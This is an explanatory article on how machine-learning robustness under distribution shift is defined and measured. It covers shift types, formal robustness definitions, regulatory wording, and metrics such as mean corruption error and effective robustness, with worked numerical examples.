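# Defining and measuring model robustness under distribution shift

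## What does it mean for a model to be robust to changed data?

A machine-learning model is a function that developers fit to examples so that it gives right answers on new cases. They usually test it on examples set aside from the same collection. People then use it on data from a different source, such as another hospital, a later year or a different group of customers. Researchers call this change in the data *distribution shift*, and they call a model *robust* if it copes with the change. What counts as coping is less settled. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, note that "robustness" is missing from the indexes of three leading textbooks, and that surveys mostly treat one kind of robustness at a time.

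As an example, Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018, which diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It owed its accuracy to details unrelated to the lungs, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Testing it on more images from the same collection cannot reveal this, because the hooks help there too. At another hospital they may not help, and the model would probably make wrong diagnoses. Changed conditions also affected a model that graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. It had matched certified ophthalmologists in development, but in a 2020 field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because staff took them in poor lighting.

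Call the distribution of the training data the *source distribution*, P, and the changed distribution on which people judge the model the *target distribution*, Q. Each gives a probability to every pair of an input x (an X-ray) and a right answer y (pneumonia or none). Accuracy on held-out data from P is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on data from Q is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The probability of a pair splits into factors in two ways:

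P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The usual types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In *covariate shift*, the frequency of inputs changes, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but the right answer for each input stays the same, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Suppose the pneumonia model is right on 95% of images from a fixed scanner and 80% of images from a portable one. Its accuracy will be 93.5% at a hospital that takes 90% of its X-rays on the fixed scanner and the rest on the portable one, but 86% at a hospital that takes 40% on the fixed scanner. The accuracy is lower at the second hospital only because more of its images come from the portable scanner.

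In *label shift*, the classes change in frequency, Q(y) ≠ P(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Suppose the model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients at the source hospital have pneumonia, its accuracy there is 81%, and about 33% of its alarms are correct. At a hospital where 30% have pneumonia, its accuracy is 83%, and about 66% of its alarms are correct. Accuracy barely changes, but a doctor who had learned to read an alarm as a one-in-three chance of pneumonia would now underestimate the risk by about half.

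In *concept shift*, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms, using data from 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and loss of smell was a weaker sign of infection. In a hypothetical example, 10% of the people tested are infected each year, and 2% of the uninfected report loss of smell. If the symptom occurs in 50% of infections in 2020 but only 10% in 2022, the chance that someone reporting it is infected falls from 74% to 36%.

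The boundaries between these types of shift are not sharp. Freiesleben and Grote classify the COVID case as label shift, which they define loosely. It does not meet the stricter definition above, because the symptoms within a class have changed. Label shift also changes Q(y | x), as in the alarm example, so it helps to reserve "concept shift" for changes in Q(y | x) that class frequencies alone do not explain. The type can also depend on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole X-ray and it determines the diagnosis, moving to a hospital without the hooks brings covariate shift, but if the input is the hook alone, its relation to pneumonia has changed. An association like the one between hooks and pneumonia, which helps on the source data but fails or reverses elsewhere, is a *spurious correlation*. A real move between hospitals probably involves all of these shifts, and an evaluator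 who sees only a fall in accuracy cannot tell them apart.

### A definition with four places

People call a coffee machine robust and leave it at that. Freiesleben and Grote argue that for a model this is incomplete, and that a robustness claim has to name four things: a *robustness target*, which must stay stable (no relation to the target distribution); a *modifier*, which changes; a *domain*, the set of changes that count; and a *tolerance*, the amount of movement allowed. Their formula is

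for all m ∈ D_M:  d_T(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α_T

Here T is the robustness target, M the modifier, D_M the domain and α_T the tolerance. The notation do(M) = m, from the mathematics of causation, means setting the modifier to the value m. The function d_T measures how far the robustness target has moved. The formula means that setting the modifier to any value in the domain moves the robustness target by no more than the tolerance.

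For the pneumonia model, let T be accuracy, M the distribution of X-rays that the model receives, D_M the distributions at three named hospitals, and α_T three percentage points. Let d_T be the absolute difference in accuracy. Suppose the model scores 90% on source data and 89%, 88% and 84% at the three hospitals. The gaps are 1, 2 and 6 points, so the model is not robust in this sense, because the third gap exceeds the tolerance. The same model would be robust if the domain excluded the third hospital, or if it included all three and the tolerance were six points.

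The words "for all" make the formula a worst-case standard. The average gap above is exactly three points and would pass, but one hospital with a gap above the tolerance is enough for the model to fail. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, where researchers weight each scenario by how likely it is. The formula also gives a yes-or-no answer, while most researchers report a number. The smallest tolerance at which the claim holds (six points here) can serve as that number.

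The choice of d_T is in effect a fifth place. If d_T is the plain difference in accuracy, a hospital where accuracy rose to 96% would count as a failure of robustness, even though few buyers would object to the rise. An evaluator who cares only about losses needs a d_T that counts only losses. A model can also be stable without being good. One that flips a coin is right half the time at every hospital, so it meets a tolerance of zero. Freiesleben and Grote accept this and treat good ID accuracy as a precondition.

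Freiesleben and Grote defend causal language against the objection that accuracy is simply a function of the data and the model, with no causes involved. They reply that models run on physical systems, and that a causal description still fits a purely functional relation, even if it is more elaborate than necessary. A better reason to keep causal language is that it shows what a comparison supports. A claim about scanners concerns what would happen if someone changed the scanner and nothing else. Two hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and often the people who write the diagnoses, so comparing them supports a claim about the combined effect of these differences.

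The domain cannot include every distribution because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any model's performance drops on some distribution. The tolerance depends on the stakes, and they would allow less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The robustness target also has to suit the model's use. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, compare a child-safety video filter with a shoplifting detector. For the filter, it matters most that the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it blocks some acceptable ones. A shop may accept false alerts as long as the detector catches most thieves. Accuracy could stay the same while the type of error that matters most for the application became more common.

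The main definitions in the research literature fill the four places differently.

| Definition | What must stay stable | What changes | Which changes count | Movement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on changed data | Accuracy | The distribution of the data in use | Named target distributions, such as other hospitals | A stated loss in points |
| Output consistency | The output for each case | The form of the input | Changes that should not matter, such as a brighter image | A stated share of changed outputs |
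| Shift sensitivity | Output or accuracy | The distribution, by a measured amount | Shifts up to a stated size | More for larger shifts, at a fixed rate |
| Label-noise tolerance | Accuracy of the model that training yields | The training labels | Stated kinds and rates of error | A stated loss against training on correct labels |

A model can meet one of these and fail another. For example, a model that reports "no pneumonia" for every image has perfectly consistent output but is useless. Researchers often omit the information in the last column, reporting how far accuracy fell and leaving readers to decide whether that is too much.

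### The fitted model and the procedure that made it

Label-noise tolerance is a property of the learning algorithm, while the other entries in the table describe a trained model. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write a learning algorithm as a function I that takes a dataset D and a list of settings λ, such as the learning rate, and returns a fitted model f = I(D, λ). Testing a claim about accuracy at another hospital requires only one trained model f and new test data. Testing a claim about wrong labels requires training at least twice, once on D and once on a corrupted version D′, and comparing I(D, λ) with I(D′, λ).

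Results about a training procedure do not carry over to a fitted model, or the reverse, without further evidence. Karl and colleagues define generalisation error as an average over both new cases and random training sets of a given size, so it is a property of the procedure. But a hospital buys one fitted model, and a procedure that averages 90% accuracy at new hospitals might still produce a model with 84% accuracy.

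Freiesleben and Grote make a related distinction between testing robustness and improving it. An auditor tests a fixed model, for instance on images from several X-ray devices. If the model fails, developers train a new one. They might alter the image backgrounds in the training data because earlier experiments found that this helps. Those experiments are evidence about the training method, so the new model still needs its own audit.

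### Natural shift and changes that an adversary chooses

In *natural shift*, things like lighting, cameras and patients change without anyone meaning to mislead the model. An *adversary* chooses changes because they make the model fail. In an example from Freiesleben and Grote, an attacker alters pictures of moles with noise too faint for people to see, and the model then classifies the moles as malignant with high confidence.

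Natural shift and attacks can involve the same robustness target and tolerance, but they differ in how a change is selected from the domain. Suppose one faint noise pattern in a million fools the pneumonia model. Random noise from a scanner will almost never produce that pattern, and a test with ten thousand random patterns would most likely show no failures. An attacker who can search for the pattern needs to find it only once. A good score under natural shift is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks. Freiesleben and Grote think attacks are pivotal for self-driving cars but irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

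Some shifts fit neither description well because the model itself causes them. If a hospital uses predicted risk to decide whom to treat first, some patients may stay away, and the model will then score a different population from the one it was trained on. Loan applicants may make small transactions to raise their credit scores, which changes the data even though they aren't trying to make the model fail. A test on data collected before the model's release will miss such responses.

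### Official definitions

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within them or their environment. These requirements partly specify a robustness target and a modifier, but not the domain or the tolerance. The article does not mention "distribution shift", and it covers adversarial examples in a separate paragraph on security. It does not prescribe a way to measure robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

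Tamponi and colleagues attribute the vagueness to the law's breadth. It covers every kind of high-risk system and leaves the details to technical standards. The researchers doubt these will be specific enough unless particular fields have their own standards.

Article 15 does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety law. The later date covers medical devices, so it would probably cover the pneumonia model too. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August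 2030.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), treats robustness and generalisability as the same thing, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The robustness target is performance, and NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should keep harm to people low. NIST leaves the modifier and the domain open, and even includes uses that nobody anticipated. At one point it writes that the system should perform "exactly" as it does in expected use, which would mean a tolerance of zero, but elsewhere it leaves thresholds to human judgement. The framework is being revised.

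In a technical report on neural networks, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC go further and define robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", including hardware failure (ISO/IEC, 2021). Given the no-free-lunch results, no useful model could meet that definition literally. The methods part of the report is less demanding. The evaluator first chooses goals and metrics, and a robustness property consists of thresholds that those metrics must meet on some set of test data.

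A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) keeps the broad definition but requires the organisation that runs the test to fill in most of the four places. The organisation must document the intended domain of use and say whether its claim concerns unusual conditions inside that domain or data from outside it. For a system that recognises the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. The draft also treats a change in proportions, such as a move from equal numbers of men and women to 80% men, as outside the domain, and adversarial examples as inside it. It distinguishes *stability*, where the output must not change, from *sensitivity*, where the output may change within limits. ISO/IEC list the draft as under development, with voting closed.

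The draft still lets the organisation choose how much loss of performance to tolerate. A system counts as robust if its loss is below a threshold that the organisation set before the test and justified in writing. If two manufacturers set thresholds of two and ten points for the same X-ray model, and both measured a five-point loss at the same new hospital, the first would have to record a failure while the second could call its product robust.

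## How much accuracy is lost on changed data, and compared with what?

Both X-ray manufacturers measured the loss as accuracy at the home hospital minus accuracy at the new one. Researchers use several other measures, and the choice can determine which of two models counts as more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Model A is right on 80% of a standard test set and 75% of a changed one, while Model B is right on 90% and 76%.

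Write acc_P for ID accuracy and acc_Q for OOD accuracy, both as fractions. Four measures then give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | acc_Q | 75% | 76% | B |
| Absolute drop | acc_P − acc_Q | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Error ratio | (1 − acc_Q) / (1 − acc_P) | 1.25 | 2.4 | A |
| Cohen's h | 2·arcsin√acc_P − 2·arcsin√acc_Q | 0.12 | 0.38 | A |

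Target accuracy is a model's accuracy on the changed data, regardless of its accuracy on the original data. The drop is the difference between the two in percentage points. The error ratio is the error rate on the changed data divided by the error rate on the original data. Model A's errors rise from 20 to 25 per hundred cases, a ratio of 1.25, and model B's rise from 10 to 24, a ratio of 2.4.

Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) applies it to robustness, but subtracts the original accuracy from the accuracy on changed data, so losses are negative there and positive here. The measure uses an arcsine transformation, which gives a change of the same number of percentage points more weight near 0% and 100%. A fall from 99% to 94% gives 0.29, while a fall from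 55% to 50% gives 0.10. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one, so the first fall is between small and medium and the second is less than small.

The three measures of loss agree about A and B, but they can disagree. Suppose model C falls from 99% to 97% and model D from 70% to 60%. C has the smaller drop (2 points against 10) and the smaller h (0.15 against 0.21). But C's errors triple while D's grow by a third, so D is more robust by the error ratio.

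A hospital that has to choose between A and B should choose B, which is more accurate on both the standard and the changed data, and therefore on any mixture of the two. A's smaller drop would matter if the hospital expected larger changes in the future. If a shift twice as large doubled both losses, A would score 70% and B 62%, but the four accuracies don't show that losses grow this way. On a test of 1,000 images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, so B's one-point lead on the changed data could be luck, but chance would rarely produce the nine-point difference between the drops.

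Taori and colleagues still call A the more robust model, because they want to separate how well a model handles a change from how accurate it was before. Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model's target accuracy with the target accuracy expected from its source accuracy.

Ackerman and colleagues wanted to replace a fifth measure, the *performance drop rate*, which divides the drop by the original score. It is 6% for A and 16% for B. The rate gives more weight to a rise than to an equal fall. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has one of −700%, so a few improvements can dominate an average. Cohen's h has the same size in both directions. The drop rate is also undefined when the original score is zero, which often happens when researchers mark single questions right or wrong.

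One study tested seven language models on questions and statements altered with typos, changed capitals, paraphrases and, for one dataset, irrelevant passages. On a set of factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was right on 37% of the originals and 33% of the variants. The effect size h, computed for each question and divided by π to run from −1 to 1, averaged −0.04, but its average absolute value was 0.15. Rewording had turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes largely cancelled in the average. The most stable model on these questions, Flan-T5-XXL, was right on only 13% of the originals, so its accuracy could not fall much.

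### ImageNet-C and its reference model

For several years the standard test of image classifiers on changed data was ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and used a computer to apply 15 kinds of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and frost) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. They asked developers not to train on the corruptions, so that the benchmark would test models on changes absent from their training data.

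Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its *corruption error* is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that it compares losses instead of levels:

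Relative CE(c) = Σ (E(s, c) − E_clean) / Σ (E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

ResNet-50, a later network, got 23.9% of clean images wrong, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Under Gaussian noise (random speckle, as in low-light photos), AlexNet's average error was 88.6% and ResNet-50's was about 71%, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80. But the noise raised ResNet-50's error by about 47 points and AlexNet's by only 45, so ResNet-50's relative error was 104. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images but lost slightly more accuracy to the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet had mostly been in accuracy, and that robustness in itself had barely changed.

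They also wrote that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, even an imaginary model that is always wrong, which would turn the score into a plain average of error rates. Any baseline does put scores on a common scale, but the choice also sets the weight of each corruption, which can change the ranking. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% for changes in brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels). On a benchmark with just these two corruptions, a hypothetical model A with errors of 30% and 70% would have a plain average of 50%, while a model B with errors of 36% and 62% would do better, with 49%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts A ahead, with 64.5 against 65.4, because a point of error under brightness then counts for more than a point under noise.

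The relative version depends even more on the reference, because its denominators are smaller and vary more. AlexNet lost 13 points to brightness and 49 to impulse noise, so a point lost to brightness counts nearly four times as much as one lost to impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images, lost roughly 53 points to Gaussian noise and 39 to JPEG compression. Its relative error was 118 for Gaussian noise but 229 for compression, because AlexNet lost only 17 points to compression.

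Mean corruption error (mCE) scores from different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C. It reports both the plain average and the mCE, which is scaled by AlexNet's errors, and takes its AlexNet figures from another paper.

The same formula is still used with newer reference models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images, under 49 kinds of alteration. For each question set, they used the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, which was Gemma-3-12B for MMBench and Molmo2-8B for MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.9 on MMBench and 89.0 on MMMU-Pro. Because the reference models differ, neither score is comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7, and the two aren't strictly comparable with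 each other.

Saxena and colleagues also divided each model's drop by its *visual gain*, the accuracy it gains from seeing the image. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B looked like the most robust of the nine models in the main comparison by this measure, with an average of −6.8%, meaning that alterations slightly helped it. By mCE it was among the worst, at 98.9. It answered only 31.5% of the questions correctly with clean images and 24.4% with no image, so it had little visual gain to lose. They also found that the severity label was a poor guide to difficulty. On MMBench, mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6.

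ImageNet-C is now largely obsolete as a test of the best image models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's model withstood the benchmark's corruptions better than any other model compared. But *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores no longer show robustness to unfamiliar data. Developers now train on hundreds of millions of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't show whether a model generalises or has seen the corruptions before.

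Li and colleagues built a replacement with six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as a mosaic made of many small unrelated pictures. Nine models trained on the same web collection differed much more on it than on older tests. The standard deviation of their scores was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on the older tests. The best of the 58 models in the full study matched or beat the best of 19 people who classified the same kinds of image in a laboratory. A human score shows that an image still contains enough information for someone to classify it correctly, whereas a comparison with AlexNet shows how much models have improved since 2012.

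### Source drop and target drop

Some corrupted images do not contain enough information to identify the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models by editing their internal representations, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the object is often hidden. No training could recover the accuracy lost on such images. A drop from source accuracy combines this loss with the loss that better training could have prevented.

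Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate them by adding a second reference score. They studied text models, and a *domain* in their work is a body of text such as reviews of one kind of product. The *source drop* is the model's score on its own domain minus its score on the new one. The *target drop* is the score on the new domain of a model trained there, minus the original model's score on that domain. The table applies their illustrative numbers to three kinds of review.

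| Training data → test data | Source model at home | Source model on target | Target-trained model on target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books → games | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Books → airlines | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Airlines → books | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| Airlines → games | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

In the first two rows the model loses 15 points. On game reviews, training on the right domain would have recovered five of them. On airline reviews it would have made things worse, so the 15 points reflect harder text. The third row is the easiest to overlook. The score rises by 15 points and nobody would complain, yet a model trained on book reviews would have done five points better still. The two drops always differ by the difference in difficulty:

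source drop = target drop + (source model at home − target-trained model on target)

Measuring target drops requires enough labelled data to train on every domain, so Calderon and colleagues assembled seven tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and summarisation, with five or six domains each. They then ran more than 14,000 domain shifts with 21 models. They fine-tuned twelve smaller models, meaning they trained them further on the source domain. They gave the other nine, which were large language models such as GPT-4, a few examples from the source domain in the prompt.

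A large source drop often meant that the new domain was harder. For fine-tuned models that generate questions, the difference in difficulty accounted for 96% of the variation in the source drop and 2% of the variation in the target drop. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 83% and 6%. Part of the link between difficulty and the source drop is arithmetic, because both are calculated from the source model's score on its own domain. But the link can be this close only if target drops vary little by comparison. It was much weaker in the two sentiment tasks, at 34% and 27%. In one of those, which asks for opinions about particular features of a product, a large fine-tuned model averaged 72 on the domain it was trained on and 50 on other domains. Differences in difficulty can't explain that gap, because every domain served equally often as source and target,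 so the differences cancel and the average source drop equals the average target drop.

This cancellation does not help someone with one model and one new domain. That person usually can't measure the target drop either, since anyone with enough labelled target data to train a model would probably just use that model. The target-trained model is also an imperfect reference. It can perform badly because its domain offered poor training data, which is how a target drop can be negative. For the language models, "training on the target" only means seeing a few target examples in the prompt.

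A simulation can provide an exact reference. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) uses an artificial population whose true probabilities are known, so the best possible predictor for the target is also known. That predictor's performance changed as the shift grew, because the diagnosis became easier or harder. The performance of a predictor from the source population reflected both this change in difficulty and the loss caused by the shift.

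Target drop alone does not settle the choice between A and B. If we compare both with the same target-trained model, which has an accuracy of 80%, their target drops are five and four points. This ranks them the same way as target accuracy does, because both accuracies are subtracted from the same number. The ranking can differ only if each model has its own reference, such as a copy trained on the target data. The result then depends on how well each design learns the target domain.

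### Quality and stability

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) report scores against two references. Their models predict where road users will move next. They made three test sets, each by holding out 15% of about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes. The first set contains the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, whom they then deleted. The second contains the scenes with the most danger to the self-driving car, and the third contains scenes with atypical road layouts.

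Both scores are ratios of errors, so higher is better. *Quality* divides the error of a naive model, which sees only the car's own past movement, by the error of the model under test. *Stability* divides the model's own error after ordinary random splitting by its error after the controlled split. Navarro and colleagues compute each ratio on the familiar scenes and on the held-out scenes, take the geometric mean of the two, and average over five error measures. Averaging their scores over the three test sets gives:

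| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The models' ranking by stability is nearly the opposite of their ranking by performance. The naive model is the most stable but performs by far the worst. AutoBot is the least stable, yet it had the lowest collision rate in every test set. On the dangerous scenes, the share of its predictions that came too close to another road user rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer's share rose by only 27%, but it went from 5.2% to 6.6%, so AutoBot was still safer on this measure.

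Like the source drop, stability does not allow for a change in difficulty. The atypical road layouts were mostly long straight roads, where it is easy to guess that a car will carry on. The naive model's error in the final position was 10.7 metres on a random test set and 7.7 metres on these layouts, which raised its stability well above 1. The geometric mean can also hide a loss on the changed data. Wayformer's error in the final position rose from 2.11 to 2.36 metres on the dangerous scenes, but its stability on that measure was still about 1.04. Removing the dangerous scenes had made the familiar set easier than a random sample, and the gain there outweighed the loss.

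Quality depends on the naive model, much as mCE depends on AlexNet. Navarro and colleagues considered a reference that assumes every car keeps a constant speed and direction. This reference would be easier to interpret, but it predicts so badly that differences between good models would mean less. They leave the choice of reference as an open problem.

### Where the loss comes from

Two models with the same drop in accuracy may need different fixes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop into three parts by cause: inputs that were already hard for the model have become more common, the relation between inputs and right answers has changed, and some inputs were rare or absent in training.

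The difficulty is that nobody can compare the relation between inputs and answers on inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a *shared distribution* S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the source and target, the density of S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on input x when the answers follow the source distribution, and R_Q(x) the same for the target. Write E_S for an average over S, and E_P and E_Q for averages over source and target inputs. The rise in error from source to target is then the sum of

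E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]  (more of the hard but known inputs)
E_S[R_Q − R_P]  (changed relation between input and answer)
E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]  (unfamiliar inputs)

The middle terms cancel when the three lines are added, so the sum is always exactly the total loss.

The pneumonia model from the earlier example has 5% error on fixed scanners and 20% on portable ones, and the two hospitals use fixed scanners for 90% and 40% of their images. If the second hospital also diagnoses pneumonia by a different standard, which adds five points of error on both scanners, accuracy falls from 93.5% at the first hospital to 81% at the second, a loss of 12.5 points. The shared distribution has about 76% fixed-scanner images. The three terms are 2.0 points for moving from the first hospital's scanner mix to the shared one, 5.0 for the changed standard, and 5.5 for moving from the shared mix to the second hospital's.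 The change of scanners therefore accounts for 7.5 points of the loss.

The division of the 7.5 points between the first and third terms is partly a matter of convention. If S were instead proportional to the smaller of the two densities, the two terms would be 1.5 and 6.0 points. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division can be arbitrary, but found that their practical conclusions hardly depended on the choice of S.

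The densities are unknown for real data, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. Source inputs that resemble target inputs get more weight, as do target inputs that resemble source inputs, so that both weighted samples resemble S. This requires labelled target data, but only enough to test a model, not to train one.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted from census data whether a person had a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia, and it was right for 70% of people there but 61% in Maryland. Of this loss, the method attributed 0.8 points to familiar inputs that were harder to predict from, 6.3 to a changed relation between inputs and employment, and 1.4 to unfamiliar inputs, with standard errors of about 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. They had designed the example so that the changed relation would cause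 most of the loss, by withholding people's education from the model. Marylanders are more educated on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

A second model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy fell on the general population. Unfamiliar inputs accounted for 17.2 points of the drop and the other terms for almost nothing, which suggested collecting data on older people. When young people were over-represented in training but older people were included, the loss from unfamiliar inputs shrank to 5.2 points and the first term grew to 2.0. In that case, giving more weight to the older people already in the data was enough to raise accuracy on the general population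 from 69% to 80%.

In the Maryland case, a missing input looked like a change in the world because the type of shift depends on what counts as the input. A large second term also does not prove that retraining would help, since the answers in the target may be less predictable from those inputs. Checking this requires a model trained on the target. The method also compares only two distributions at a time, requires some overlap between them, and works only for measures that average an error over individual cases.

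A shift can also come from a fault in the data, such as a software error that starts to blank out a field, rather than a change in the people the data describes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) address the common case where labels for the new data are late or missing. They reproduce the observed changes on older data with known labels, treating population changes and data faults separately, to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would recover. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

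## Is the model more robust, or only more accurate?

Suppose a developer changes the training method, and a model's accuracy on shifted data rises from 68% to 75%. The new method may have made the model more robust to the shift, or it may have made the model more accurate on all data. OOD accuracy alone can't show which happened, and the drop and the error ratio can't do so reliably, because they also tend to vary with ID accuracy. The table gives four invented models whose developers did nothing special to prepare them for the shift.

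| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.6% | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 67.9% | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 81.4% | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 89.6% | 5.4 | 2.1 |

The last model has the highest OOD accuracy and the smallest drop, but the worst error ratio. The same formula gives all four models' OOD accuracy from their ID accuracy, so they differ in OOD accuracy only because they differ in ID accuracy. A measure of robustness separate from accuracy should give them all the same score.

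### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness*, ρ (rho), as

ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

where f is the model and β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary model whose ID accuracy is x. To estimate β, they took standard models, which developers had trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any method aimed at robustness. They measured each model's ID and OOD accuracy, put both on the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and fitted a straight line. Converting the line's prediction back to a percentage gives β.

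The four invented models lie exactly on the line

logit(acc_Q) = 0.9 · logit(acc_P) − 0.5

For an ID accuracy of 80%, the logit is ln 4, or 1.39. The line maps this to 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of 67.9%. Model A from the earlier example, with accuracies of 80% and 75%, therefore has an effective robustness of about +7 points. Model B has accuracies of 90% and 76%, but the line predicts 81.4%, so its effective robustness is about −5 points.

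The logit scale matters because a straight line through plain percentages can't hold over the whole range when accuracy is capped at 100%. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. The invented line raises the ID odds to the power 0.9 and multiplies the result by 0.61, so odds of 4 to 1 become about 2.1 to 1.

A high ρ does not make a model useful, because a training method can raise ρ while making the model worse on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore added *relative robustness*, τ (tau). If f′ is the model that results from applying some method to model f, then

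τ(f′) = acc_Q(f′) − acc_Q(f)

Suppose a developer applies a method to model A, and its accuracy falls to 70% ID and 68% OOD. The line predicts 56.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 70% ID accuracy, so effective robustness rises from 7.1 to 11.5 points. Relative robustness is −7 points. The change in effective robustness (ρ) equals relative robustness (τ) plus the fall in expected OOD accuracy. Effective robustness rose because expected accuracy fell by 11.3 points, more than the 7 points of OOD accuracy the model lost. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method should have a positive score on both measures.

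### What 204 models showed

In 2020 Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The most important of these was ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. People classify the old and new images about equally well, but a typical ImageNet model with 75% accuracy on the old test set loses around 12 percentage points on the new one.

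On the logit scale, the line's r² (the share of variation it explained) for the standard models was 1.00 after rounding. For ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, r² was 0.95. Progress on ImageNet therefore predicted most of the progress in OOD accuracy on these sets.

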